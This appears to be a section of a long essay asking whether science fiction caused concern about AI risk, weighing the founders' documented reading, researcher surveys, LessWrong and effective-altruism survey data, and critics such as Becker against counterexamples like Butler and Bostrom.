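This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Suppose Darwin's earlier reading was half geology and half botany. A book with the same mixture would score zero. One that is 60% geology and 40% botany would score 0.03 bits, and one that is 90% geology and 10% botany would score 0.53 bits.

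Darwin began by choosing books close to what he had recently read, and later moved towards more surprising ones. These changes roughly matched the periods into which historians had already divided his career. The researchers also arranged the same books by publication date and found that Darwin's order had bigger jumps from one book to the next. He was combining subjects in a way that the books' writers, taken together, had not.

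That study was about how Darwin chose books. *The Development of Darwin's Origin of Species* (2018), a later paper by the same researchers, compares his reading with his writing. It applies the model to his unpublished essays of 1842 and 1844, the first edition of the *Origin*, and the essay on natural selection that Alfred Russel Wallace sent him in 1858. The comparison can show whether a draft resembles the books Darwin had read by the time he wrote it more closely than the ones he read afterwards.

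Even if a person's writing resembles the books they read, the books may not have influenced it. Darwin chose books about subjects that already interested him, so his writing would have resembled them even if he had learned nothing from them. Any study of the founders would have the same problem, since a teenager who is already thinking about intelligent machines will look for novels about them.

One remedy is to compare books that a person read with similar books that they did not. In an invented example, a woman who writes regularly about computers reads a certain novel in June. Her writing differs from the novel by an average of 0.9 bits before June and 0.6 bits afterwards. Over the same months, the average difference between her writing and ten similar novels that she never read falls from 0.9 to 0.7 bits. Her interests were moving in that direction anyway, so only 0.1 bits of the 0.3-bit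 fall could be due to the novel itself.

Even a topic model would miss some kinds of influence, so somebody would also have to read the passages. The model can detect that someone has started to write about rebellious machines, but not easily that he has become more willing to believe in them. It may also give a high score to someone who discusses the novel only to attack it.

### What the founders would have to find

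Yudkowsky's dated writing is the easiest of any founder's to obtain, but the earliest part is missing. The Extropians' list started in 1991. *AI Risk & Opportunity* describes the posts from before 1998 as private by agreement among subscribers, and Muehlhauser thought it nearly impossible to get everyone's permission to publish them. A reader then pointed out that the available archive already included posts from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong. The available posts therefore go back to 1996, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom first appear in this history. They don't show what either man had read before then, or what other list members had told each other about AI in the previous five years.

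Yudkowsky's missing reading list would be more useful than further posts. The library's loan record for *True Names and Other Dangers* could confirm the date and show which other books he borrowed that year. School essays or letters from before the loan could be compared with his later writing. Without them, nobody can measure a change in 1996, because the available record of his writing starts after that change would have happened.

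The important period for Bostrom is from 1989, when he began to educate himself, to 1998, when he published his first paper on superintelligence. Library loans from Helsingborg and his universities would test his statement that he read no science fiction, and his notes from those years would be better evidence still. His later audiobook purchases would come too late to explain his concern, though they would be easier to trace. Khatchadourian described him listening to a great many audiobooks, and a seller's account would list the titles and dates.

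Tallinn may still have the files of Yudkowsky's posts that he put on his phone. If the phone recorded when he opened them, those records would show which arguments he had read before he sent his email in 2009. A list of the novels he bought in the preceding years would allow a fair comparison with fiction. Without it, the nonfiction would look decisive simply because it was the part of his reading that a computer had logged.

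Russell would need to look for older papers. His copy of *Small World* might contain a date or a margin note beside the conference scene. Drafts of the 1995 textbook could show when that scene was added to the final section, and whether an earlier version included the question of what would happen if AI succeeded but didn't mention Lodge. If so, Russell already had the question and took only the joke from the novel.

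## What do surveys and interviews of researchers show?

Better records might settle what four founders read, but many other people have since become concerned about AI risk, and few of them will have biographers to document their reading. Interviews and surveys can reach these people, but few have been done. In *AI & SF?*, McCarty (2022) asked an email list of humanities scholars for good studies of AI and science fiction, and repeated Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard's complaint that empirical studies had been lacking.

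Existing studies give some evidence that fiction brings people into scientific careers and into the communities where they hear about AI risk. They give almost no evidence that it makes people worry about AI, mainly because none of them compares what worried and unworried researchers have read.

### Twenty AI researchers in the UK

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard made a start with a pilot study. *What AI researchers read* reports their interviews about leisure reading with twenty practising AI researchers based in the UK, and combines them with evidence that other people had already collected. It identifies six areas in which literature plays a part: research focus, career choice, the formation of communities, science communication, ethical thinking and the modelling of future societies. In a shorter account for general readers, Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell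 you*, gave examples of each:

- A researcher on network technology said that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* had not given his team their ideas but had made them think about a cooler interface. Another, who works on computers that deal with human emotion, said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of how people behave.
- Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to become an expert in cognitive robotics, like his heroine Susan Calvin.
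- A major AI research centre in the UK has communal areas named after Asimov and Iain M. Banks. One researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them.
- Researchers use famous stories to explain their work to the public, either as examples or to point out how badly the stories represent it.
- Some find stories useful for thinking about ethics. One named the films of Andrei Tarkovsky, and another named Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*.
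- Others use them to imagine the societies that AI might produce. Their models included Banks's Culture novels, Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and, for a world without work, the Bloomsbury group.

None of the six areas covers fear of AI or the belief that machines will surpass people. The last two come closest, but the novels Dillon mentions under them are hardly warnings about AI. In Banks's Culture, people live very comfortably under the care of superhuman machines. Dillon mentions *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* under communication, and writes that such stories sometimes influence researchers, who also have to contend with them when talking to the public. Tallinn had the same trouble with pictures of the Terminator.

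The examples also suggest that people find uses for whatever they happen to have read, including uses the writer never intended, such as applying Agatha Christie's work to computer programming. Interviewers might have collected a similar list by asking about music, since Russell credits a piece by Samuel Barber with part of his thinking about what AI is for.

Dillon is cautious about stronger claims, saying that a story very rarely inspires an invention directly and that the famous examples often turn out to be apocryphal or less clear-cut than they seem. In one example she gives, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was inspired by the space elevator in Arthur C. Clarke's fiction and spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory trying, without success, to design a pulley that would haul things into space.

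The biggest limitation here is that Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard chose interviewees who work on AI, not people who worry about it, and plenty of AI researchers think the worry is silly. If all twenty had grown up reading Asimov, that would suggest something about who goes into AI research. To learn about the origins of the concern, we would need to know whether the worried ones had read differently from the rest.

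Twenty people are enough for drawing up a list of roles, which is what the study was for. Suppose that literature plays a certain role for one AI researcher in ten. The chance that a random sample of twenty includes at least one such person is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

For a role that affects only one researcher in fifty, the chance falls to 33%. But twenty people are far too few to estimate how common a role is. If ten of them had mentioned it, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. So Dillon asks for more qualitative and quantitative research to test the six categories on other groups, media and sciences. She also wants research on whether a shared canon of science fiction keeps some people out of the field, since the interviews suggest that white Anglo-American men wrote most of that canon.

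### Fourteen scientists and engineers at NASA

An American study, earlier than the UK one, focused on careers. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, a June 2009 conference paper by Fleischmann and Templeton, describes interviews with fourteen people at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center about how the science fiction they read in childhood had affected their careers and research.

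The two researchers recorded and transcribed the interviews, then separately read the transcripts line by line and listed every factor that had influenced someone's choice of career. They compared their lists and grouped the factors into ten clusters. One was science fiction, which included Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein as well as *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*. The others were the space programme, informal education such as museums and kits, formal education, the job market, luck, personal attributes, values, family and friends, and the physical environment, which included a fascination with the night sky. Every cluster appeared in more than one interview.

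They also found eight ways in which science fiction could affect science, including introducing people to science, supplying ideas for inventions, providing a shared culture and reinforcing an existing interest. One interviewee said that science fiction "kept me interested in science and astronomy". Reinforcement is easy to overlook because it involves no moment of conversion, but this report counts it as influence if the person would otherwise have drifted into something else.

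Science fiction's influence is difficult to separate from that of the other items on the list. For example, watching the Moon landings may have led a child both to want to work for NASA and to read Heinlein. Fleischmann and Templeton warned of bias in self-reports, called questions about childhood influences on a career "highly speculative", and said that their sample was too small to show how likely any factor was to have an effect. Yet they concluded that the study provides empirical evidence that science fiction influences careers and research. It is safer to conclude that some scientists believe science fiction influenced their own careers and research.

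Science can also influence fiction. Fleischmann and Templeton (2008) described the relationship as "mutual shaping" in *Past futures and technoscientific innovation*, and Dillon calls it a two-way street. A novelist may get an idea from a laboratory, and a teenager who reads the novel may later work in a laboratory. If that reader credits the novel and the interviewer doesn't ask where the novelist got the idea, the interviewer will credit fiction with an idea that came from science.

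Fleischmann and Templeton did not ask about AI, and they interviewed only scientists and engineers, so their study left out people who loved *Star Trek* but chose other careers. They planned a broader survey to test their findings, but again only of scientists and engineers.

### People who work on the long-term future

Some surveys do include people who work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a funder that had also given Russell's centre its first grant, ran the most detailed one. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes its respondents as doing, or interested in, "longtermist priority work". Longtermists give great weight to how the distant future turns out, and many try to prevent catastrophes that would cut it short, including those that AI might cause. The survey covered 217 people between September and November 2020. Open Philanthropy invited them mostly because it or its advisers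 expected them to do an unusual amount of good.

Open Philanthropy asked each person for an "origin story" of one or two paragraphs, then asked how they had first learned about the ideas of effective altruism or related ideas. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The related ideas were most often rationality and Bostrom's writing on existential risk. People were 20 on average when they first came across any of these ideas, and 27% were 18 or younger. A friend, partner or other personal contact played a part in 36% of cases.

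In another part of the survey, Open Philanthropy came close to asking about novels. It asked people what had increased the good they could expect to do, beginning with ages 11 to 19, and suggested a hobby or a particular book as possible answers. Respondents then chose the four most important factors, or five in an early version. This produced 867 entries. About 62% of them, ranging from medical school to "my mom", did not fit the organisers' categories.

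A childhood novel would have fallen within the 62%, but the published results don't include how many people named one. Rose said the open questions revealed no important influence he hadn't expected, though he meant influences connected with effective altruism, which would exclude Asimov. Open Philanthropy may therefore already have some of the best evidence on this subject, since 217 people wrote about their teenage years without being asked about science fiction. Someone would only need to read the answers and count how many mention it.

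Among the influences that Open Philanthropy did count, the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer received a lot of credit. But conversations mattered more than writings. Particular people received roughly 30% of the credit for the most important effects, while books, blog posts and other written works received about 15%. Critics and defenders of the concern both tend to look for the novel or argument that convinced somebody, but it may have been a friend who did. Huw Price, for example, had heard the arguments many times before he shared a taxi with Tallinn.

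The survey also shows how much a question can affect the answer. When people chose from a list of 34 influences, Open Philanthropy came first or second, depending on the measure. On measures that used their unprompted answers, it came thirteenth or fifteenth. Respondents knew who was running the survey and that it was not anonymous. Rose suspected that some people who were asked whether an organisation had helped them instead answered whether they liked it. People who like *2001* could easily do the same if asked whether it had influenced them.

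Rose also acknowledged in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey is "primarily data about success stories". It largely missed people who had encountered the same ideas but did not pursue them.

### Harry Potter as a recruiter

One work of fiction, Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, does appear repeatedly in these surveys. It is fan fiction in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, Yudkowsky published the first chapter on 28 February 2010, a year after he started LessWrong, and the last on 14 March 2015.

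*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* has brought many people to LessWrong. In 2023, 149 of the 523 users who said how they had found the site (28.5%) named the story, more than any other source. Even among users who had arrived in the previous five years, long after the last chapter, the share was 21.5%. *2012 Survey Results*, which covers 1,195 responses, reports 22.1% for the story, 23.5% for links from other blogs, and 22.4% for users who had been there since Yudkowsky was writing on Overcoming Bias.

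Effective altruists mention the story less. In 2024, 111 people named a book that had introduced them to the movement, and about five of them (4.5%) named this one. That is an undercount, because others mentioned the story after giving LessWrong as their source. In *EA Survey 2022*, which reached more than 3,500 people, Sleegers and Moss found that only books by Singer and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill were named more often. But books, articles and blog posts together had introduced 13.1% of respondents, while personal contacts had introduced 22.6%.

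*EA Survey 2020*, by Moss, Schmiess and Reinstein, asked, "Where did you first hear about Effective Altruism?" Of the 1,912 people who answered, 16.3% chose a personal contact and 12.8% chose 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. Open Philanthropy's respondents that year, who were picked for their work on the long-term future, were somewhat more likely than these to have come to effective altruism through the Harry Potter story.

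### Bringing people in and giving them the idea

More than a quarter of the users of LessWrong, where much of the discussion of AI risk has taken place, say they came because of Yudkowsky's story about wizards. A critic could cite this as evidence that the concern comes from fiction. However, the story appeared too late to have given Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Tallinn the concern. It is also about how to think, and a reader who enjoyed it and followed Yudkowsky to LessWrong would have found his essays about AI there. The story would have played the same role for that reader as the lighthouse novel did in Anna's case.

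This still counts as influence by the counterfactual test, because a reader who would not otherwise have opened LessWrong might never have started to worry about AI. It may be the largest influence any work of fiction has had on the field. But to show that people learned to fear AI from a plot, critics need evidence that the plot expressed that fear and that readers got it from the plot.

*A taxonomy of EA origin stories* makes a similar distinction about friends. Some people's friends convinced them of effective altruism, while others already agreed with the ideas and only heard the name from a friend. In the survey it discusses, 126 people had first heard of effective altruism from friends, but 237 said that personal contact had been important in getting them into it. "How did you first hear of this?" and "What convinced you?" need to be separate questions for novels too.

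When a friend had recommended the Harry Potter story and the reader then spent a long time on LessWrong, Rose credited the story rather than the friend. He reasoned that any friend could have made the recommendation, but nothing else could have taken the story's place. He admitted that this distinction might be ill-advised and that he might have applied it inconsistently. His reasoning is much like the counterfactual test, but some of these readers would probably have found LessWrong later through a blog, which would make the story's effect smaller than the referral figures suggest.

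The 2012 survey also shows that people who find LessWrong don't necessarily worry about AI. When asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100, only 13.5% of respondents chose "unfriendly AI", compared with 23% for an engineered pandemic and 14.5% for environmental collapse. Respondents could choose only one answer, so some of the others may have worried about AI too.

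The survey's organiser offered the data for download, so anyone could check how many of the 262 respondents who had come through the Harry Potter story chose AI. If their route made no difference to their views, about 35 of them should have done so, and chance alone would seldom take the number below 25 or above 46. A count of 35 would suggest that the story mostly brought in readers, while 70 would suggest that it attracted or produced people with a particular fear of AI.

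The same survey's organiser found that beliefs in aliens, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and the simulation hypothesis, among others, tended to go together, and called them the "scifi cluster". The name describes what the beliefs sound like, but could be misread as a finding about what people read. The survey asked whether people had read the Harry Potter story, but not whether they read science fiction.

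### Why the unworried matter

Suppose somebody does ask, and finds that 80 of 100 AI researchers who worry about AI read science fiction when they were young. (These figures are invented.) That result would mean very little until someone asked 100 researchers who don't worry the same question.

If 75 of the unworried researchers also read science fiction, the likelihood ratio is

80% ÷ 75% = 1.07.

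If a researcher is equally likely to be worried or unworried, learning that she has read science fiction raises the probability that she is worried from 50% to only about 52%. If only 40% of the unworried had read it, and the worried researchers' answers were unchanged, the ratio would be 80% ÷ 40% = 2 and the probability would rise to 67%.

The figure for the unworried could even be 90, which would give a ratio of 0.89. Science fiction readers would then be slightly less likely to worry than other researchers. This is plausible because the novels Yudkowsky read as a boy made him feel safe, and Tallinn thinks stories about friendly robots mislead people in East Asia.

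These ratios measure how closely reading and worry go together. A ratio of 2 would not mean that fiction had caused the worry, because something else could have led to both, or people who were already worried might have sought out novels about AI. A ratio close to 1 would be more informative, because it would be hard to reconcile with the claim that science fiction is a major cause of the concern, unless another factor was hiding the effect.

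None of these studies has the comparison group this calculation needs. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed AI researchers but did not set out to compare the worried with the unworried. Fleischmann and Templeton included no one outside NASA. The 2012 LessWrong survey included both groups, but they all read the same website and were asked about only one work of fiction. Open Philanthropy asked people to leave out anything that was equally true of their siblings or classmates, so each person had to imagine a comparison group, though most people have only a rough idea of what their classmates were reading at fourteen.

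### A survey that would help

A useful survey would randomly sample people who had published at the same large AI conferences, so that the groups it compared had similar training and similar chances to hear the arguments. The invitation would describe a study of researchers' education and early interests, because mentioning science fiction would make fans more likely to reply.

Questions about reading would come before any question about AI risk. People would first list the books and films they remembered best from before they were eighteen, then go through a checklist that included popular science, fantasy, detective stories and a few titles that do not exist. Claims to have enjoyed a non-existent novel would show how much other respondents were exaggerating. People would then say how likely they thought it was that AI would escape human control, when they first took the possibility seriously,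 and what they had been reading at the time. The question of whether fiction had influenced them would come last, if at all.

The answers could help to separate the three rival claims about fiction:

| Claim | What the worried researchers' answers would look like, compared with the others' |
|---|---|
| Fiction supplied the idea | More stories about machines beyond human control, read before they met the arguments |
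| Fiction prepared people to take the idea seriously | More science fiction of every kind, including the cheerful kind |
| Fiction only illustrated the idea | Much the same early reading, though they may quote it more often |

A survey would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 75%. With 100 in each group, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, though a gap between 80% and 40% would be obvious.

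Memory would still be a problem, because people who now fear AI may recall *The Terminator* more easily than people who don't. A study could avoid this by asking first-year computing students what they have read, then asking them about AI some years later. If one in ten came to worry about AI, the study would have to start with about 5,700 students, and keep in touch with all of them, to detect the smaller gap.

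A cheaper improvement would be to interview real siblings, whom Open Philanthropy only asked people to imagine. Siblings usually have the same parents and often grew up with the same books, so upbringing would be a less likely explanation for any difference in how worried they are. Most of the researchers' siblings would not be AI researchers themselves, though, and many would never have heard the argument that the researchers found convincing. The interviewer would have to explain it before asking whether they were worried.

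## Would the concern have arisen without fiction?

The claim that there would be no concern about AI risk without fiction is about a world nobody can observe, one without stories about machines that turn on their makers. A survey could compare researchers who read science fiction with researchers who didn't, but both groups grew up in a world full of those stories.

How well the claim can be tested depends on what counts as fiction. If golems, genies and *Frankenstein* count, then probably every society has had some, and there is no society without fiction to use as a comparison. Most critics mean the science fiction that American magazines began to publish in the 1920s, and the books and films that grew out of it. Many people lived before that fiction or never read it, and evidence about them can count for or against the claim.

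### The case that fiction was necessary

Becker (2025), a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, wrote *More Everything Forever* against what he calls the ideology of technological salvation. Its believers expect technology, and above all superhuman AI, to solve every problem, including death. In Kritik Bakis' interview *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* (2025), he said that believers claim to have got their ideas from science, but really got them from science fiction and Christian apocalyptic movements. In a conversation with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he gave fiction a smaller part, tracing much of the ideology to eugenic and millenarian thought of a century ago, "filtered through bad readings of science fiction". On this second account, fiction was necessary only if the older ideas had no other way to reach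 Silicon Valley.

Becker infers that these ideas came from outside science, partly because they lack scientific support. But people can also reach unsupported ideas by reasoning badly from real facts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 bestseller popularised the Singularity, bases his forecasts on Moore's Law, the long-running growth in computing power. Becker argues that this growth will end, according to net.wars' 2025 review of his book, *More Everything Forever*. If Becker is right, Kurzweil has misjudged a real trend, and he could have made that mistake without reading fiction.

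Some of Becker's evidence about named people is good. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, somebody asked what people could build to change the world. The investor Peter Thiel suggested choosing from "the list of science fiction books from the '50s and '60s", and mentioned robots and AI among the items. The statement is public, dated and in Thiel's own words, but it is about what to build, not what to fear. The evidence about Jeff Bezos is weaker. Becker observes that Bezos gives reasons for going into space that Arthur C. Clarke had given in 1951, but the resemblance doesn't show that Bezos took them from Clarke.

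Becker also discusses Yudkowsky, whose ideas open the book. The passages that Farrell (2025) quotes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* are also about hopes, for perfect health, immortality and mansions with robotic servants.

A critic can answer that the fear came from the same idea as the hope. In Farrell's account, longtermists, rationalists and believers in the Singularity all found inspiration in Vinge's idea, which offered a glorious future if superhuman AI served people and possible extinction if it did not. The source of the hope would then also be the source of most of the fear. This argument is stronger than Becker's evidence about billionaires, because it doesn't require every worried person to have read the novels. Yudkowsky's history partly supports it, since he hoped for superintelligence before he feared it. But he went years without the fear, and arguments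 about goals changed his mind.

The phrase "bad readings" creates another problem for Becker, who thinks Thiel misunderstood both *Star Wars* and *Dune*. Nautilus makes a similar complaint about Elon Musk, who has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Iain M. Banks described, although Banks's utopia pushes billionaires to the margins. If readers can take nearly the opposite of what a story contains, their own wishes must explain much of what they take from it. Becker partly concedes this in Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, where he says the ideas appeal to the very rich because they excuse what the rich already want to do. The historian Jill Lepore says in Scientific American that technology leaders read Robert Heinlein and Asimov but never Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin or Ted Chiang. People who choose stories to suit their ambitions could probably have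 found another excuse if those stories had not existed.

Critics often cite Becker together with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the term "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their 2024 paper, they examine how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can, became a dominant goal, as DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* explains. In the abstract, they trace the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century and do not mention fiction. They regard talk of "safety" as a way for the people building AGI to avoid accountability. That explains how companies use the concern, and it would be compatible with almost any account of where the concern began.

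The paper's evidence about named people includes a table of affiliations. Globaia, which summarises the paper, cautions that its claim is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, and that not everyone associated with those ideologies holds all the views described. An affiliation can show whom someone worked with, but not what they read or what frightened them.

If Gebru and Torres are right, the ideas descend from political and scientific writing, so fiction is less likely to have been necessary. The novelist Charles Stross argues in Scientific American that science fiction passed older ideologies, including Russian cosmism, which grew out of mystical theology, on to today's billionaires. The two accounts would then be compatible, because fiction would have spread ideas that began elsewhere. To show that fiction was necessary, the critics would need to show that the ideas could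 not have spread another way.

### The case that it was not

The argument for worrying about AI is short. A very capable machine will do better at almost any goal, good or bad for people, if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Anyone who has watched a computer carry out a badly written instruction already understands most of this argument.

Several people did reach this concern, or come close to it. Besides Turing and Good, Khatchadourian quotes two others. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), warned that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, described the central problem of the field that Yudkowsky and Bostrom later helped to create. He said that people must keep a computer's goals attuned to their own, though he was not convinced that this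 would be difficult.

The most useful case is the earliest, Butler's 1863 essay on machines as humanity's successors, which came out about sixty years before the first science-fiction magazine. Its title, "Darwin among the Machines", shows that he started from Darwin. He may have been partly joking, but he evidently did not need the genre to arrive at the idea. More than a century later, Bostrom also came to the concern without science fiction, if his account of his reading is accurate.

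Critics can reply that these people knew such stories. Turing named *Erewhon*, Wiener thought of the sorcerer's apprentice, and Good himself remarked on science fiction. Defenders answer that people mention stories because their readers know them, and that the arguments work as well without the stories. Neither side can settle the question, because that would require somebody who had never heard such a story. To explain Butler, critics also have to cite *Frankenstein* or the golem, which makes their claim too broad to test.

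Turing, Wiener, Good and Simon all knew some form of the idea that AI could be dangerous, but no field formed around it for decades. A field also needed people who thought the idea was worth a career, and those who did around 2000 came disproportionately from a mailing list full of science-fiction readers. The idea follows from a short argument, which explains why it kept turning up but not why those people in particular acted on it. Bostrom is the obvious counterexample, although he also joined the list.

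### What Vinge got from writing stories

Vinge fits both cases, because he was a mathematician and a novelist. By his own account, he arrived at the idea of the Singularity when he tried to write about the future and his extrapolations failed, rather than from a novel he had read.

A novelist has to describe the future in detail, while a forecaster can stop at a rising curve. In his 1993 essay, Vinge pointed out that writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science, have to write specific stories about everything technology may do. They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead. Now even an empire confined to our own solar system seemed to belong to a time after superhuman minds, whose behaviour no human author could work out. Vinge reached a future he could not describe by trying to write fiction about it.

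Other people approached the same idea without writing novels. Vinge cited the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a 1950s conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intelligence. But Good had already written about superhuman intelligence, and K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were near and could be a threat. If Vinge had written only mathematics, these ideas would still have been in print, and somebody would probably have combined them later.

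Vinge also drew on his experience of computing in his fiction. He got the idea for his 1981 novella *True Names* after chatting with a stranger who was logged in to the same computer. Both used false names, and each tried to identify the other. Vinge ended the chat by claiming to be a program that simulated a personality, and afterwards realised that he "had just lived a science-fiction story".

In *True Risks?*, the historian Janet Abbate collected what computer scientists said about that novella. In it, hackers in a shared virtual world fight a mysterious enemy, the Mailman, who turns out to be a runaway AI from a military project, designed to operate inside larger systems and gradually gain power. This story should have been more likely than any other to teach programmers to fear AI.

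They learned other things from Vinge's *True Names*. Mark Pesce, a pioneer of virtual reality, wrote that he was one of the people who had dedicated their careers to realising Vinge's vision. Chip Morningstar and Randall Farmer said it had inspired Habitat, their online game of 1985, and put Vinge's face on the game's money. Tim May, who read it in 1986, used the term "True Name" in his 1988 manifesto for untraceable communication. Leonard Foner, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, read it as a warning about government surveillance. Daniel Hillis, who built a famous parallel supercomputer, only recommended it to readers who wanted to imagine virtual worlds.

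These tributes are some of the best evidence that a story can influence computer scientists. May's is especially good evidence because the borrowed term appears in a document from the time. The collection is biased, since several of the tributes come from an anniversary edition of the novella, whose editor had little reason to invite people it hadn't impressed. But that bias makes the absence of AI from the tributes more striking, because even admirers of a story with a murderous AI took from it ideas about virtual worlds, false names and encryption. Almost three decades after the novella came out, Abbate remarked that few people seemed to fear an attack by self-aware software.

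Marvin Minsky was the exception. He devoted a keynote speech at a science-fiction awards banquet to the novella *True Names*, then wrote an afterword for its 1983 edition. There he called designing goal-achieving programs that make themselves increasingly powerful "the ultimate risk". The novella clearly prompted him to write this down. It doesn't seem to have put him off AI, because in the afterword he also looked forward to programs that write other programs, and he ended with advice on how to make machines intelligent.

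So Vinge's stories seem to have spread many enthusiasms and very little fear. His influence on the concern ran mainly through his commentary and his essay, then through Yudkowsky to other people. Influence of this kind shrinks with each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 60% chance that Vinge needed to write stories to reach his idea, a 50% chance that Yudkowsky needed Vinge, and a 70% chance that Tallinn needed Yudkowsky. The chance that Tallinn's concern depended on Vinge's storytelling is then

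0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21%.

### A cause behind both

A taste for science fiction and a fear of AI might also go together because something else causes both. Such a common cause can create a strong association even if reading has no effect on the fear.

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 2,000 have a strong technical curiosity. Of these, 90% read science fiction and 10% worry about AI. Of the other 8,000, 30% read science fiction and 1% worry about AI. Within each group, readers and non-readers are equally likely to worry.

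| | Read science fiction | Of these, worried | Don't read it | Of these, worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 1,800 | 180 | 200 | 20 |
| Not curious | 2,400 | 24 | 5,600 | 56 |
| Everyone | 4,200 | 204 (4.9%) | 5,800 | 76 (1.3%) |

Readers are almost four times as likely to worry, although taking away all their novels would not change one person's mind.

Net.wars reports that Becker thinks a different common cause, fear of death, lies at the core of these movements. That explanation fits Bostrom, whose concern is hard to trace to fiction because he says he had read no science fiction. Daniel Hill, a philosopher who knew Bostrom as a graduate student, told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew out of an "understandable desire to live forever". Yudkowsky, who had read plenty of science fiction, also wanted to live more or less forever, which is what we would expect if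 the wish mattered and the novels didn't.

A horror of dying may lead people to think hard about superhuman AI, but it explains less well why some of them fear it. Kurzweil wants to defeat death as much as anybody and, according to Becker, hopes to recreate his dead father as an AI. Yet he is also the best-known optimist about the Singularity.

To be a common cause, a trait must also come before the reading. A friend of the net.wars reviewer said he first read about living long enough to live for ever when he was about eight and already devoted to science fiction. If he got the wish to live for ever from a story, then fiction was still a cause of his later beliefs, through that wish.

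Science fiction and futurism may have common origins. Farrell's later essay in Programmable Mutter, *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum*, points out that Hugo Gernsback published both *Amazing Stories*, the magazine that launched the genre, and *Technocracy Review*, a short-lived journal about a movement that wanted engineers to run society. Becker likewise told Kritik Bakis that the early science-fiction writers took many of their ideas from the same sources as the technocrats and others. A modern technologist can therefore have the same hopes as a 1940s novelist without having read him, because both inherited them from earlier sources.

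Science fiction and popular science did not always treat transhumanist ideas alike. According to *There and Back Again*, a study of transhumanism in both, science fiction turned against promises of mind uploading and immortality in the 1980s and took them up again in the twenty-first century. Yudkowsky was a child between those two shifts. He said he grew up with *Great Mambo Chicken*, a popular science book about uploading, so readers could still find these ideas outside fiction when novelists had become sceptical of them.

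### Readers, non-readers and worry

Examples of named people can disprove simple claims about fiction's role in concern about AI risk, but only if those people have said themselves whether they read science fiction and what they think about AI. A biographer's guess is not enough evidence, nor is the fact that someone owned books they probably read.

| | Worried about AI | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
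| Has read science fiction | Vinge, Yudkowsky today, Tallinn, Musk, Amodei | Becker, Farrell, Yudkowsky in 1998 |
| Says he did not read it | Bostrom | Nobody |

Musk belongs in the table because he has written about Banks and has called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He made that remark while recommending *Superintelligence* by Bostrom, the one founder who says he read no science fiction. Musk's case also shows why the rule about own words matters. Fortune (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography, says Asimov's robot stories influenced Musk's part in founding OpenAI, but in the tweet it quotes as support, Musk said that Asimov was fundamental to the creation of SpaceX.

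Amodei has praised the values of Banks's Culture as "a winning strategy". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called Banks's *Consider Phlebas* "very formative", but he was recommending it as an optimistic picture of life after AGI. That doesn't show how worried he is, so the table omits him. Becker calls himself a "science fiction junkie" who met many of these ideas in high school or earlier and thought them bad. Farrell says a William Gibson story influenced him when he was young, and he doubts that current methods will produce self-improving AGI any time soon. He and Becker are unworried because they reject the forecast, not because they trust such a machine to be kind.

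Russell is missing because a comic novel about literary critics does not show that he read science fiction. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, would need a statement about his early reading to qualify. Minsky's reading and his view of the danger are both documented, but he fits neither column because he named the danger and continued his work.

The grid shows that reading science fiction is not enough to make someone worry about AI, since Becker, Farrell and the young Yudkowsky all read it and did not worry. If Bostrom remembers correctly, reading it is not necessary either. Yudkowsky's two entries are especially helpful because they describe the same person at different times. His reading, upbringing and personality were much the same in 1998 as a few years later, so none of them can fully explain why he began to worry.

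Science fiction could still make worry about AI more likely without guaranteeing it, and its ideas could have reached Bostrom through his friends. The grid also doesn't establish that the founders' reading came before their concern. Tallinn, for example, named his favourite novels only after he had become known for his concern.

The sample is also too small to give a meaningful rate of concern. Counting Yudkowsky once, by his present view, five of the seven science fiction readers are worried about AI (71%), as is the only non-reader (100%). Taken literally, these figures would suggest that reading science fiction reduces worry. Adding one unworried non-reader would lower the second figure to 50% and reverse that conclusion.

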